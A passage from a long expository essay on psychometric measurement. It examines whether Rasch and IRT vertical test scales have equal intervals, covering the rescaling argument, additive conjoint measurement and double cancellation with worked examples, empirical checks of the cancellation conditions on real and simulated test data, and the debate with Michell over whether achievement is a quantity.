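| Chance of success on item B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1.79 |

For item A to have a logistic curve, the distance between groups 1 and 2 must be about three times the distance between groups 2 and 3. For item B, the first distance must be less than half the second. No spacing of the groups satisfies both conditions, so the two-parameter model is false for these items on every scale.

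An analyst could then drop the logistic form and let each item have its own curve, as in nonparametric IRT and, in particular, the approach named after Robert Mokken. According to Chen and colleagues, Mokken's model requires only that there be a single ability and that the chance of success on each item never fall as ability rises. A stricter version also requires that the curves not cross. Items A and B satisfy both versions, because success on each item becomes more likely from one group to the next and item A is easier in every group. Yet the results on item A suggest that the large gap is between the first two groups, while the results on item B suggest that it is between the last two.

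In such a model, ability is only a position in an order. *Smoothness-constrained model for nonparametric item response theory* (2017) replaces the ability scale with ordered classes. The method assigns each person to one class and estimates each class's success rate on each item, requiring only that the rates rise from class to class. Numbering three classes 1, 2 and 10 instead of 1, 2 and 3 would not change the model.

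Peress (2012), in *Identification of a Semiparametric Item Response Model*, considers a model between Mokken's and the logistic one. It assumes that all the items' curves have the same shape, but not what that shape is. The data then determine people's abilities once a zero and unit are chosen. If the shape can differ between items, the data determine a single ability only up to an increasing transformation. A scale can therefore have equal spacing without the logistic formula, provided the items' curves share a shape.

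But whether curves share a shape also depends on the scale. When Rasch items are plotted against logits, each curve is a copy of the others, moved sideways. When they are plotted against odds, each curve is a copy of the others, stretched horizontally from zero. The curve for difficulty 1 then reaches any given height at 2.72 times the odds at which the curve for difficulty 0 reaches it. We get logits if we require sideways copies and odds if we require stretched ones. Both patterns are simple, and both scales fit the answers equally well.

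An analyst who leaves the curves free can still obtain a spaced scale by assuming how ability is distributed among pupils. Chen and colleagues note that the curves and the distribution of ability can change together without affecting the distribution of answers, so the analyst must fix one to estimate the other from the data. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) fixes the distribution. If the chosen distribution is normal, the spacing comes from the assumption that ability is normally distributed, as it did in Thurstone's method, and someone who doubts that assumption has no reason to accept the spacing.

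### What the argument leaves open

The rescaling argument proves that the fit of a model cannot by itself establish equal intervals. It cannot prove that the units of a vertical scale are unequal, because it also applies to length, which has equal units. A physicist could replace every length x with exp(x), rewrite the laws of physics to match, and predict every experiment as well as before.

Nobody concludes that length is only ordinal. If one rod is longer than a second by the length of a certain stick, and a third rod is longer than a fourth by the same length, the two differences are equal. Anyone can check this by laying the stick against the rods, so the equality is a fact about the rods and the stick, whatever numbers are written on them. Equal differences in length appear as equal differences between the usual numbers, and would appear as equal ratios between the physicist's odd ones.

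A case for equal units of achievement needs a fact of this kind about pupils and items. Where the Rasch model holds, one candidate is that Clara and David each multiplied their odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every item, which is true whatever numbers we assign to their abilities. But David also added 2.72 times as much to his odds as Clara added to hers on every item. The model's fit doesn't show which of these facts, if either, concerns the amount they learned, so a case for equal units needs more than a model that fits. The theory of conjoint measurement tries to derive equal intervals from the way ability and difficulty combine, and other proposals look for a unit outside the test.

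## What would test data have to look like to support equal intervals?

To show that two gaps in ability are equal, test makers need a common standard to compare them against, as a measuring stick is for lengths. Additive conjoint measurement, a theory from the 1960s, uses a pair of test items, one harder than the other. The gaps between two pairs of pupils count as equal if, in each pair, the abler pupil is as likely to succeed on the harder item as the weaker pupil is on the easier one. This works only if pupils' chances of success follow a pattern that the theory specifies exactly.

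### What the numbers have to mirror

Conjoint measurement belongs to the representational theory of measurement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes as the most influential mathematical theory of measurement to date. The theory holds that numbers measure something if relations among the numbers match observable relations among the things. Rods are the standard example. If we place two rods side by side, we can see which is longer, and the longer rod gets the larger number. If two rods laid end to end match a third, the third rod's number is the sum of the other two.

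Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, divide the theory into two problems. The existence problem is which observable facts guarantee that suitable numbers exist. For rods, these facts include that joining two rods in either order gives the same combined length, and that adding the same rod to each of two others never reverses which is longer. The uniqueness problem is how much choice we have in assigning the numbers. For length, we can choose only the unit. We can take any short rod as the unit, lay copies of it end to end to make equal steps, like the centimeter marks on a ruler, and count how many steps fit into anything else.

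Ballou argues that only this view offers a way to settle disputes about equal units. Some psychometricians assume from the start that a trait has a true interval scale, which leaves nothing to check. Others hold that a trait exists only as a term in a model. If so, two models define two different abilities, and an analyst can ask only which is more useful.

Abilities cannot be joined end to end as lengths can. We cannot combine a pupil who knows fractions with one who knows decimals to produce a third whose ability is the sum of theirs. Norman Campbell, a physicist on the British committee that could not agree about measuring sensation, concluded that psychologists had no real measurement, because measurement needs an experimental basis, joining operations were the only known basis, and psychology had no such operations of its own. Stevens replied that any consistent rule for assigning numbers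 counts as measurement. Luce and Suppes agree with Campbell that the numbers must rest on observed relations, but deny that joining is the only relation that can support them.

Campbell's demand for evidence was reasonable. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed measuring sensation by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a stimulus that a person can detect. He treated each one as an equal step in sensation but, as Luce and Suppes note, gave no empirical grounds for this.

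### A trade-off in place of a ruler

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that intervals can also be derived when two factors jointly affect an outcome that we can at least put in order. The economist Gérard Debreu had published a closely related result in 1960. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gas, whose volume depends on its temperature and pressure. Heating the gas makes it expand, and raising the pressure makes it shrink again. If the same rise in pressure cancels two different rises in temperature, those two rises are equal in at least one respect. We can test this just by checking that the gas has returned to its earlier volume. Luce (1965) points out that the construction relies on a trade-off between two independent components and does not require joining anything.

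On a test, the two factors are the pupil's ability and the item's difficulty, and the outcome is the chance of a correct answer. Ballou explains that the theory uses only the order of these chances, so it matters whether one pupil's chance on one item is higher than another pupil's on another item, but not by how much.

On the publisher's scale, which reports Rasch abilities as 500 + 50θ, a pupil who scores 400 has a 0.12 chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0. A pupil who scores 420 has the same chance on an item of difficulty 0.4, so replacing the easier item with the harder one exactly cancels the 20-point lead. The same replacement cancels the lead of a pupil at 620 over a pupil at 600, since the first has a 0.88 chance on the harder item and the second has a 0.88 chance on the easier one. The change of items therefore serves as a measuring stick, and the two 20-point gaps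 are equal by that measure.

A vertical scale usually needs a chain of such comparisons. An item that is hard for a second grader may be so easy for ninth graders that nearly all of them get it right, and an analyst would struggle to tell a chance of 0.998 from one of 0.999. Fifth graders can link the two grades. If a swap between two easy items offsets both a gap between second graders and a gap between fifth graders, those gaps are equal. If a swap between two hard items offsets both the same fifth-grade gap and a gap between ninth graders, then the second-grade and ninth-grade gaps are equal too.

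Whether two gaps count as equal must not depend on which swap the analyst uses to compare them. If a swap between two geometry items offsets both the gap between Paula and John and the gap between two stronger pupils, any other swap that offsets one of these gaps must also offset the other. Otherwise the same two gaps would be equal under one swap and unequal under another.

### The conditions

Write (a, x) for pupil a's chance of success on item x. An additive scale gives each pupil a number A and each item a number E, its easiness, so that the order of the chances always matches the order of the sums:

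(a, x) ≥ (b, y) exactly when A(a) + E(x) ≥ A(b) + E(y)

Luce and Tukey proved that such numbers exist if the chances meet the following conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordering | Of any two chances, one is higher or they are equal, and the comparisons never run in a circle. |
| Independence, or single cancellation | A pupil who has a better chance than another on one item has a better chance on every item. An item that is easier than another for one pupil is easier for every pupil. |
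| Double cancellation | If (a, y) ≥ (b, x) and (b, z) ≥ (c, y), then (a, z) ≥ (c, x). |
| Solvability | For any two pupils and any item, some other item exactly offsets the difference between the pupils. |
| Archimedean condition | No gap is infinitely large compared with another, so enough copies of a small gap will exceed any larger one. |

The theorem also establishes that if A and E are suitable numbers, the only other suitable numbers are rA + s and rE + t, where r is positive and the same for both. The analyst may therefore choose a zero point for pupils, a zero point for items and one unit that they share. Everything else about the spacing follows from the order of the chances, so A is an interval scale.

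A real test cannot have an item for every possible gap, but Perline, Wright and Wainer say in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that technical conditions like this often plausibly hold as an approximation. But a table of probabilities can clearly violate independence and double cancellation.

### A failing table and a passing one

The table below gives three pupils' chances of answering each of three items correctly, in two cases. The left three columns show an invented case that does not support equal intervals. The right three follow the Rasch model, with pupil abilities of −1, 0 and 1 and item difficulties of 1, 0 and −1.

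| | Failing: hard item | Failing: medium item | Failing: easy item | Rasch: hard item | Rasch: medium item | Rasch: easy item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Frank | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Grace | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

In the failing case, Grace does better than Frank on every item, and Frank does better than Emma. The easy item is the easiest for everyone, and the hard item is the hardest. The pupils and items are therefore consistently ordered, but no additive scale fits the data.

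Emma has a better chance on the medium item (0.50) than Frank has on the hard one (0.45), so going from hard to medium must be worth more than Frank's lead over Emma. Frank has a better chance on the easy item (0.70) than Grace has on the medium one (0.65), so going from medium to easy must be worth more than Grace's lead over Frank. Together, these two steps must be worth more than Grace's lead over Emma, so Emma should have a better chance on the easy item than Grace has on the hard one. But Emma's chance is 0.55, and Grace's is 0.60.

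In symbols, the first two comparisons are

A(Emma) + E(medium) > A(Frank) + E(hard)

A(Frank) + E(easy) > A(Grace) + E(medium)

If we add the two lines, A(Frank) and E(medium) appear on both sides and cancel, which is where double cancellation gets its name. What remains is

A(Emma) + E(easy) > A(Grace) + E(hard)

and the table contradicts it.

Stretching or squeezing the chances would not help, because the argument uses only their order. Perline and his co-authors compare this to the statistical question of whether changing the scale of an outcome can remove an interaction. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Changing the scale sometimes removes the interaction, but no change that preserves order can do so in Emma, Frank and Grace's case.

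The Rasch case passes. Emma's chance on the medium item equals Frank's on the hard item (0.27), so switching from the hard item to the medium one exactly offsets Frank's lead over Emma. Frank's chance on the medium item equals Grace's on the hard one (0.50), so the same switch also offsets Grace's lead over Frank. The two leads are therefore equal. Switching from the medium item to the easy one gives the same result, because Emma's chance on the easy item equals Frank's on the medium one (0.50), and Frank's chance on the easy item equals Grace's on the medium one (0.73). Double cancellation also holds, because Emma's chance on the easy item equals Grace's on the hard one (0.50).

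A table that passes may not fix the size of the gaps between pupils. Suppose we repair the failing table by raising Emma's chance on the easy item from 0.55 to 0.62. We can now find additive numbers, such as 0, 2 and 8 for Emma, Frank and Grace, and an easiness of 0, 4 and 11 for the hard, medium and easy items. But we could also use 0, 2 and 60 for the pupils and 0, 40 and 99 for the items. In both cases, adding each pupil's number to each item's gives nine sums in the same order as the nine chances. That order shows that Grace's lead over Frank is larger than Frank's lead over Emma, but it could be 3 times or 29 times as large.

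Adding items with difficulties between these three would narrow the range of possible spacings. Solvability ensures that there are enough items to leave only one. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* addresses the separate question of whether the order fixes the spacing when the number of pupils and items is finite. The Rasch case also has only nine chances, but its exact ties mean that the pupils must be equally far apart.

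In a larger table, every choice of three pupils and three items has to pass the double cancellation test, and a table of ten pupils and ten items contains 14,400 such choices. Even if all of them pass, the whole table may not be additive. Perline and colleagues cite a published table that satisfies both independence and double cancellation but has no additive scale. Ruling out such cases requires checking longer chains of inequalities, in which more terms cancel.

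### Which models satisfy the conditions?

In the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on θ − b, the difference between a person's ability and an item's difficulty, and rises with it. If we let A = θ and E = −b, the chances of success have the same order as the sums A + E, so an additive scale exists. The chances therefore satisfy independence and double cancellation.

Perline and colleagues point out that the theory does not require a particular curve to turn the sums into chances, so the normal curve would satisfy it as well as the logistic one. This partly answers the charge that interval claims are circular because they rest on a formula chosen for convenience. An analyst who knew the true chances, and found that they met all the conditions, could work out both the spacing of ability and the curve without assuming a formula. For example, if the chances followed the Rasch model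 exactly and the pupils and items were varied enough, an analyst who insisted on the normal curve would find that ability and easiness no longer combined by addition.

Supporters of the Rasch model often stress that its item curves never cross. Equal intervals require this, but it is not enough, since the items in the failing table don't cross either. Luce and Suppes explain that if it were enough, we could turn any set of non-crossing curves into parallel straight lines by stretching the axes, which is not possible in general.

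Curves that cross violate independence. For example, if two items have a difficulty of 0 and discriminations of 1 and 2, a pupil with an ability of −1 has a 0.27 chance of answering the first correctly and a 0.12 chance on the second. A pupil with an ability of 1 has chances of 0.73 and 0.88. The first item is easier for the weaker pupil and the second is easier for the stronger one, so the items have no common order of difficulty, let alone equal intervals. *A Multidimensional Model to Facilitate Within Person Comparison of Attributes* (Davison, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1977 paper by Brogden showing that the Rasch model satisfies the conditions and concluding that the two- and three-parameter models do not.

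Some psychometricians infer that only the Rasch model can provide an interval scale. Ballou replies that "this goes too far", because the theory has an extension for items that differ in discrimination. David Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky set it out in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). In the extended version, each item has a discrimination D as well as an easiness, and the order of the chances matches the order of

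D(x) × [A(a) + E(x)]

The two-parameter model has this structure. To build the scale, an analyst sorts items into sets with the same discrimination. The ordinary theory applies within each set, so the analyst can use its items to measure the gaps between pupils. Each set has its own unit, so a set with twice the discrimination may give gaps that are all twice as large. But the ratios between gaps must be the same in every set. If Grace's lead over Frank is twice Frank's lead over Emma on one set of items, it must be twice as large on every set. When the chances of a correct answer meet these extra conditions, ability is again unique up to its zero point and unit.

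The two-parameter model can support equal intervals, but the data have to meet more conditions. Each set of items must pass the tests for an additive scale, and all the sets must agree.

If all the items are equally easy to guess, guessing raises pupils' chances of answering correctly without changing the order of those chances. If some items are easier to guess than others, it can change the order, especially for weak pupils, who gain the most from guessing. Ballou warns that unless all the items are equally easy to guess, answers to a multiple-choice test may look additive only until the analyst allows for guessing. He expects that theorists could extend the result to the three-parameter model in much the same way, but he had not seen anyone do it.

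Davison and colleagues use conjoint measurement for a different purpose, to put different traits, such as reading and mathematics, in the same unit. Their Equal Units model divides each trait into a part that all the traits share and a part of its own. It assumes that every item is equally sensitive to both parts, so one more point on either has the same effect on the expected answer. The model fit well when they applied it to the answers of 586 chronically mentally ill patients to 14 questions about their satisfaction with family, finances and health. Satisfaction with family had the largest variance, at 2.26, compared with 1.90 for finances and 1.50 for health, although the margins of error overlapped. Equal units in this sense allow comparisons between traits. But the model relies on the logistic curve for the spacing within each trait, so it adds no independent evidence that a point is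 the same size at low and high levels.

### Ballou's reply to the rescaling argument

Ballou uses conjoint measurement to answer the claim that ability can only be ordinal because any order-preserving rescaling fits the answers equally well. Lord's rescaling, for example, makes the steps from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2 on the old scale unequal. But if the conditions for conjoint measurement hold, the same swap of one item for a harder, equally discriminating one offsets either step. The old scale represents this by giving the steps the same length, and the new scale does not.

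Ballou objects that Stevens's rule about admissible transformations is empty until someone specifies what information a scale must preserve. If only the order of the pupils counts, Lord's scale is as good as the original. If equal differences must also mark gaps between pupils that offset the same swap of one test item for another, we can only shift the scale or change its unit. Ballou rejects the rescaling argument's assumption that only order matters.

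His reply refutes the claim that ability must be ordinal, but it leaves open a choice of scale. The theorem represents the combined effect of ability and easiness as a sum, and Luce and Suppes note that taking exponentials gives an equally valid scale on which the two multiply. Gaps that offset the same swap then become equal ratios instead of equal differences. For test scores, the choice is between logits and odds.

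For gases, physicists use the multiplicative scale. A 10 percent rise in pressure cancels a rise in temperature from 300 to 330 kelvins, and it also cancels a rise from 400 to 440. Physicists still treat the second rise as larger, because other laws connect temperature to quantities such as energy and give them reasons to prefer kelvins to the logarithm of kelvins. Similarly, an object's mass depends on its volume and its material, and Luce and Suppes show how physicists can match the volume scale derived from this trade-off to the one they get by joining volumes together. Test makers can't do the same, because they have no joining operation to match their scale to.

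If the conditions hold, the rises from 400 to 420 and from 600 to 620 are equal in that the same change of items offsets either one. The fit of a formula alone cannot establish this fact about pupils and items. It may or may not be what people mean by an equal amount of learning, and Ballou accepts that another relation, outside the test, could give a different interval scale for the same pupils.

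### Running a Rasch program is not enough

Ballou's defense of equal intervals depends on a condition that users of test scores often forget. The scale has equal intervals if pupils' chances of answering items correctly have the right structure, and applying the Rasch model cannot give them that structure. Ballou raises this objection to a report by the Consortium on Chicago School Research, which had rescaled the Iowa tests with the model. The Consortium said that this produces, in theory, a "linear test score metric" on which one can compare the gains of pupils who start at different levels.

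Perline and colleagues describe a simple way to estimate Rasch abilities by converting each pupil's chances to log odds and averaging them. For the failing table, this gives Emma, Frank and Grace averages of −0.07, 0.28 and 0.80. Frank appears to lead Emma by 0.35 logits, and Grace appears to lead Frank by 0.52. These distances look exact, although we have just seen that no additive scale exists for these pupils and items. The fitted model puts both Emma's chance on the easy item and Grace's chance on the hard item at about 0.60. Emma's actual chance is 0.55, the largest misfit in the table. The other eight fitted chances are within 0.04 of the actual ones.

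Some supporters of the Rasch model leave this condition out. In *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, Linacre and Fisher answer a critic who doubted that the model measures in the sense used in the physical sciences. Linacre replies that one more unit adds the same amount wherever one starts, so that "Rasch measures have the practical status of physical measures." This is true of the numbers in the model, but it applies to the pupils only if their chances of success are additive.

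Other theorists doubt that the Rasch model belongs to representational measurement. Luce and Suppes leave ability testing out of their survey because, they say, it "definitely is neither a branch of nor a precursor to" the subject, and they complain that its practitioners state no axioms. The psychologist Andrew Kyngdon objects that the Rasch model does not start from real relations among observable things. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) replies that fitting the model could in principle produce a conjoint scale, though it does not do so automatically. On this view, the answer depends on what counts as a relation in the world, which philosophers have not settled.

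The doubt is partly practical, because nobody can see Emma's 0.55 chance on the easy item the way they can see which of two rods is longer. She answers the item once, correctly or not, and Perline and colleagues note that giving it to her repeatedly would not produce independent answers. An analyst therefore has to estimate the chances in the tables, usually by grouping pupils who seem to have the same ability.

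## Have real tests met these conditions, and what would that prove?

Researchers have checked only a few real tests against the cancellation conditions, and in the clearest results the tests failed. Ballou warned that it is difficult to confirm whether pupils and items have the required structure. Answers are noisy, and pupils at opposite ends of a vertical scale rarely take the same items. Even if a test passed, that would not settle the question, because specialists disagree about whether achievement is a quantity.

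### The first two data sets

In 1979, Perline, Wright and Wainer made the earliest attempt to test these conditions, using two sets of data. One contained records for 490 people on a nine-item checklist for predicting whether released prisoners would violate parole. The other contained test answers from 1,010 people that Rasch had published in 1960. Perline and colleagues grouped people by overall score and estimated each group's chance of success on an item as the share of the group who scored a point on it.

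*ConjointChecks* (Domingue, 2024), the manual for a free program that checks the conditions, reproduces both tables. The parole data clearly violate independence, which requires that if one item is easier than another for one person, it is easier for everyone. Here are two of the nine items.

| Total score | People | Scored a point on item A | Scored a point on item B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | 6% | 51% |
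| 4 | 84 | 52% | 64% |
| 5 | 82 | 73% | 68% |
| 6 | 86 | 95% | 77% |

Item A is much harder than item B for low scorers and easier for high scorers. Between scores of 2 and 6, the log odds of a correct answer rise nearly five times as much on item A as on item B. Rasch's data seem to fit the conditions far better. The seven items have the same order of difficulty in all 13 groups, apart from a few ties and one reversal by a single percentage point.

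The manual reports a violation rate of about 9 percent in the parole data and 4 percent in Rasch's. A low rate can hide a large departure, because a check is easy to pass when it compares very weak with very strong people, or very easy with very hard items. Even the higher rate may therefore seem small for items that differ as much as A and B.

Perline and colleagues concluded that the parole data did not satisfy the conditions. Student and Read (2025) point out in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* that this analysis did not account for sample size or chance.

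### Telling a violation from noise

Student and Read give an invented example from a 20-item test. On one item, 72 percent of people with a total score of 9 answer correctly, compared with 69 percent of people with a total score of 14. The lower-scoring group's higher success rate would violate the conditions if it were real. But if each group has 50 people, each percentage has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a 3-point difference is no evidence of a violation.

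In 2001 the statistician George Karabatsos introduced a check that allows for such error. A computer generates many sets of chances that follow the required order and are plausible given the answers. These sets give a range for each group and item that should contain the true chance with 95 percent probability if the conditions hold. The check counts a violation when the observed percentage falls outside that range.

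Ben Domingue, an education researcher, later revised the method because Karabatsos's version was stricter than conjoint measurement requires. Domingue's version draws several thousand random sets of three score groups and three items. It also gives larger groups more weight, so that a few unusual test-takers can't dominate the result.

Karabatsos (2004) proposed a general way to test axioms on data and tried it on 16 axioms, including double cancellation. Karabatsos (2017), in *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood*, tests the whole hierarchy of cancellation conditions at once. Testing the whole hierarchy matters because a table can satisfy double cancellation and still have no additive scale.

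### A reading scale designed for equal units

The boldest claim of success is for the Lexile scale, which covers both readers and texts and bases a text's difficulty on features of its prose. Andrew Kyngdon tested the cancellation conditions on the answers of 9,909 fourth graders and concluded in 2011 that reading ability and the difficulty of reading items are quantitative, meaning that they differ in amount and not only in order.

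Kyngdon was more cautious in *Finally the breakthrough?* (Trendler, 2011), an online discussion of the result among measurement specialists. He had needed to rearrange the table before it was consistent with the conditions. The data came from a study with another purpose, and he called any judgment of the Lexile theory premature. He also thought the error in individual item difficulties, about 170 Lexile points, was a problem.

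Jack Stenner, who headed the company that owns the scale, was more confident. He argued that a 100-point rise in a reader's ability offsets a 100-point rise in text difficulty, so the reader's success rate stays at, say, 75 percent, and that such trade-offs hold up only on an interval scale. This is the right kind of evidence, but it supports equal intervals only if the trade-off is the same for weak and strong readers and across different pairs of texts.

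Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, applied the revised check to a reading test that its makers had designed to have equal intervals. In simulations with 15,000 people and 45 items, the check had already distinguished data that met the conditions from data that did not. According to Student and Read, the real test violated the conditions more than twice as often as similar data simulated from the Rasch model. Domingue's 2012 dissertation of the same title also describes an existing scale that seemed to pass under Karabatsos's method but failed under the revised one. That scale was probably the Lexile, the best-known example of a scale that had seemed to pass.

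Domingue's dissertation also examined how much it matters when data fail the conditions. When Domingue fitted the Rasch model to certain data that did not follow it, the estimates were compressed at low abilities. This would make weak pupils' gains look smaller than they were, which would hide part of a slowdown in growth rather than create one. The distortion had only small effects in simulated evaluations of schools and educational programs. Student and Read expect many analyses to be robust to small violations, but they cite evidence that studies of growth over time can be quite sensitive to them.

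### How many test-takers does a check need?

Domingue's simulations used samples as large as a state testing program's. Student and Read asked whether the check also works with 250 or 1,000 people. They simulated tests of 20 and 50 items, with item difficulties either close together or widely spread. In some tests, every item had a discrimination of 1, as in the Rasch model. In others, discriminations ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 or from 0.5 to 1.7. The table gives the average violation rate over about 100 simulated data sets for each combination.

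| People | Items | Difficulties | Rasch data | Discriminations 0.8 to 1.2 | Discriminations 0.5 to 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | close | 5.7% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 20 | spread | 3.2% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 50 | close | 11.2% | 11.2% | 13.4% |
| 1,000 | 50 | spread | 7.0% | 7.2% | 8.3% |
| 250 | 20 | close | 12.9% | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 250 | 20 | spread | 8.5% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
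| 250 | 50 | close | 19.9% | 19.9% | 20.0% |
| 250 | 50 | spread | 15.2% | 14.5% | 14.6% |

The Rasch data have an additive structure by construction, yet their violation rates range from 3 to 20 percent, so a rate means little on its own. Longer tests have higher rates, probably because the same people are divided among more possible scores, leaving fewer people at each score. Student and Read criticize an earlier analysis that took any rate above 5 percent as evidence against an interval scale, even though all its data had been simulated from the Rasch model.

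They solve this by computing a separate benchmark for each test. An analyst fits the Rasch model to the real answers, uses the fitted model to simulate 100 data sets of the same size, and runs the check on each one. If the real violation rate is above the 95th percentile of the simulated rates, the analyst rejects the claim that the Rasch scale has equal intervals.

Student and Read tried this on tests of 50 items with widely spread difficulties. With 1,000 people, the procedure rejected 97 of 100 data sets whose items had discriminations from 0.5 to 1.7, and wrongly rejected 3 of 100 Rasch data sets. With 250 people, it rejected only 6 of the data sets with varying discriminations and 2 of the Rasch data sets. A pass with 250 people is therefore almost no evidence that a test meets the conditions.

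Even with 1,000 people, the check can miss smaller departures. When discriminations ranged only from 0.8 to 1.2, the distribution of violation rates overlapped with that of the Rasch data by 79 to 93 percent. An item with a discrimination of 1.2 is 50 percent steeper than one with 0.8, so a test could pass even if its items differ this much.

Student and Read then checked 1,000 people's answers to 24 mathematics items from the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test, which was not explicitly designed to produce an interval scale. The test failed because its violation rate was 8.1 percent, higher than that of any of the 100 simulated data sets, which averaged 5.4 percent and reached at most 6.9 percent.

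The usual fit statistics had not revealed a problem. Rasch analysts often accept an item if its fit statistics are between about 0.7 and 1.3, where 1 is ideal, and the Swedish items ranged from 0.81 to 1.24. A publisher who reports only fit statistics has not shown that a scale has equal intervals.

The result rules out equal intervals for the Rasch scale of this test, but not for a scale from the two-parameter model, because conjoint measurement has an extension for items that differ in discrimination. Student and Read leave testing that extension to future work. The violation rate also doesn't measure the size of the distortion. A rate of 8.1 percent could occur whether a point at the top of the scale is worth slightly more than a point at the bottom or several times as much.

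Few researchers have used these methods. Among 67 works that cite Domingue's 2014 article, Student and Read found only a handful that applied them.

### The comparisons missing from a vertical scale

Domingue's program groups people by the number of items they answered correctly, which makes sense only if everyone took the same items. On a vertical scale, pupils in different grades take different sets of items. Briggs's simulated tests for grades 3 to 6 include 4,000 pupils and 50 items, but only 40 percent of the possible pupil-item pairs have answers. Third graders took items 1 to 20, fourth graders 11 to 30, fifth graders 21 to 40, and sixth graders 31 to 50, so grades two or more years apart have no items in common.

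Double cancellation compares three pupils on three items. Each item is used with a different pair of pupils, so every pair must have taken an item in common. In this design, no check of double cancellation can include both a third grader and a fifth grader. An analyst could find a perfect additive structure in each pair of neighboring grades without testing whether third and fifth graders fit into a single structure.

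Longer chains of comparisons can connect them. Suppose a third grader does as well on item 12 as a fifth grader does on item 22, and as well on item 18 as the same fifth grader does on item 28. If the chances are additive, item 22 must be harder than item 12 by the same amount as item 28 is harder than item 18. Fourth graders took all four items, so their results can be used to test this. A strong fourth grader who does as well on item 22 as a weaker classmate does on item 12 must also do as well on item 28 as that classmate does on item 18.

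Karabatsos demonstrated a method for testing longer chains in 2017, but used a classic survey and simulated data rather than linked grade tests. Each added comparison also adds sampling error, so a chain from grade 3 to grade 8 would need very large samples.

Giving pupils in every grade the same test, as the Iowa program does for linking, would fill in the table but would not make the comparisons precise. If a difference must be twice its standard error, distinguishing a success rate of 50 percent from one of 67 percent, a difference of 0.7 logits, takes fewer than 70 pupils in each group. Success rates of 98 and 99 percent also differ by 0.7 logits, but distinguishing them takes almost 1,200 pupils in each group. Items that suit second graders would therefore provide little information about differences between ninth graders.

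*Measuring Growth With Vertical Scales* (Briggs, 2013) comes closest to addressing the problem. It proposes using the conditions of conjoint measurement to test whether the variable behind a vertical scale is quantitative, and illustrates the approach with a hypothetical example and the Lexile research. But Kyngdon's 9,909 pupils were all in fourth grade, so even if his favorable result had held up, it would not have shown that a point means the same in second grade as in ninth.

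Some indirect evidence from tests that do span grades suggests that they don't meet the conditions. On the i-Ready mathematics test, Student and colleagues found that the differences between grades depended on whether the shared items came from the upper or the lower grade. In an additive structure, any set of shared items should give the same difference, apart from sampling error. Student and Read also expect violations when an item's difficulty differs between groups of equal ability.

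### Is achievement a quantity?

These checks stem from a criticism by the psychologist Joel Michell. An attribute can have an order without having amounts. Army ranks are ordered, for example, but there is no amount of rank between a corporal and a sergeant to compare with the amount between a captain and a major. Michell holds that researchers must test empirically whether mathematical ability is more like rank or more like length before they can claim to measure it.

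In a 2000 article, Michell called psychometrics, the field that builds and analyzes tests, a pathological science. He argued that its practitioners accept that psychological attributes are quantitative without seriously testing the idea, and that they disguise this failure. He recommended conjoint measurement as the proper test. In 2011 he still saw no evidence that abilities, attitudes or personality traits are quantitative.

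Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accept part of this criticism. In classical test theory, the older approach to scoring, a person's true score is the average they would get over endless independent repetitions of the test. Such an average exists by definition for any test, so no data could show that it is not a quantity. They also agree that psychologists too often add up item scores and call the sum a measurement.

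But they argue that IRT is different. An IRT model assumes that the attribute is quantitative, that it alone accounts for the answers, and that item curves have a certain shape. Together these assumptions lead to predictions, and analysts regularly reject models whose predictions fail. A failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong, but this is true throughout science, because a hypothesis is always tested together with other assumptions. Philosophers call this the Quine–Duhem thesis.

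This is a good answer to the word "pathological" but a weaker one to the question of equal units. A rescaled ability variable would fit the answers equally well, so passing a test of fit supports the usual spacing only if there is already a reason to prefer the usual curves. The Swedish result also shows that a Rasch scale can pass routine tests when the conditions for equal intervals fail. Michell's complaint that ordinary practice leaves the important question untested therefore still has force.

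Borsboom and Mellenbergh also argue that a test can fail the cancellation conditions even when the attribute it measures is a quantity. They take abilities to be real attributes that exist whether or not anyone can construct a scale for them. Suppose intelligence is a quantity, and one item on a test leads very intelligent people to look for a more complicated answer than the test maker intended. That item might be harder than another for the most intelligent people and easier for everyone else. The item would make the conditions fail, though it would still give some information about intelligence.

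They add that a set of items is extremely unlikely to have exactly equal discriminations. They see the conditions as a useful check for models that assume additivity, but not as a definition of measurement. This view makes it harder to conclude from the Swedish failure that mathematical ability is merely ordinal. A publisher who wants to claim equal intervals still needs positive evidence about the particular scale.

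*In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* (Graves, 2003) argues that no test could meet Michell's standard. No behavior depends on exactly one trait, so every real test departs at least slightly from the conditions, and a large enough sample will reveal the departure. Graves suggests accepting scales that are good enough for a given purpose. Engineers can similarly build bridges using Newton's mechanics, even though it fails sufficiently precise tests.

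This is reasonable, but to judge whether a scale is "good enough," we need to know how unequal its units are. To compare growth in third and eighth grade, for instance, we would want to know that a point at the top of the scale represents between 0.9 and 1.1 times as much achievement as a point at the bottom. We cannot derive such a range from any of the violation rates.

Graves also describes an alternative approach, defining an ideal quantitative attribute within a model and asking only how much of the data it explains. Similarly, a physicist might describe a vibrating piano string as a pure wave, knowing that the description leaves something out. The ideal attribute has equal units by definition, but it remains an open question whether equal steps on it are equal amounts of what children learn.

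### The paradox of perfect answers

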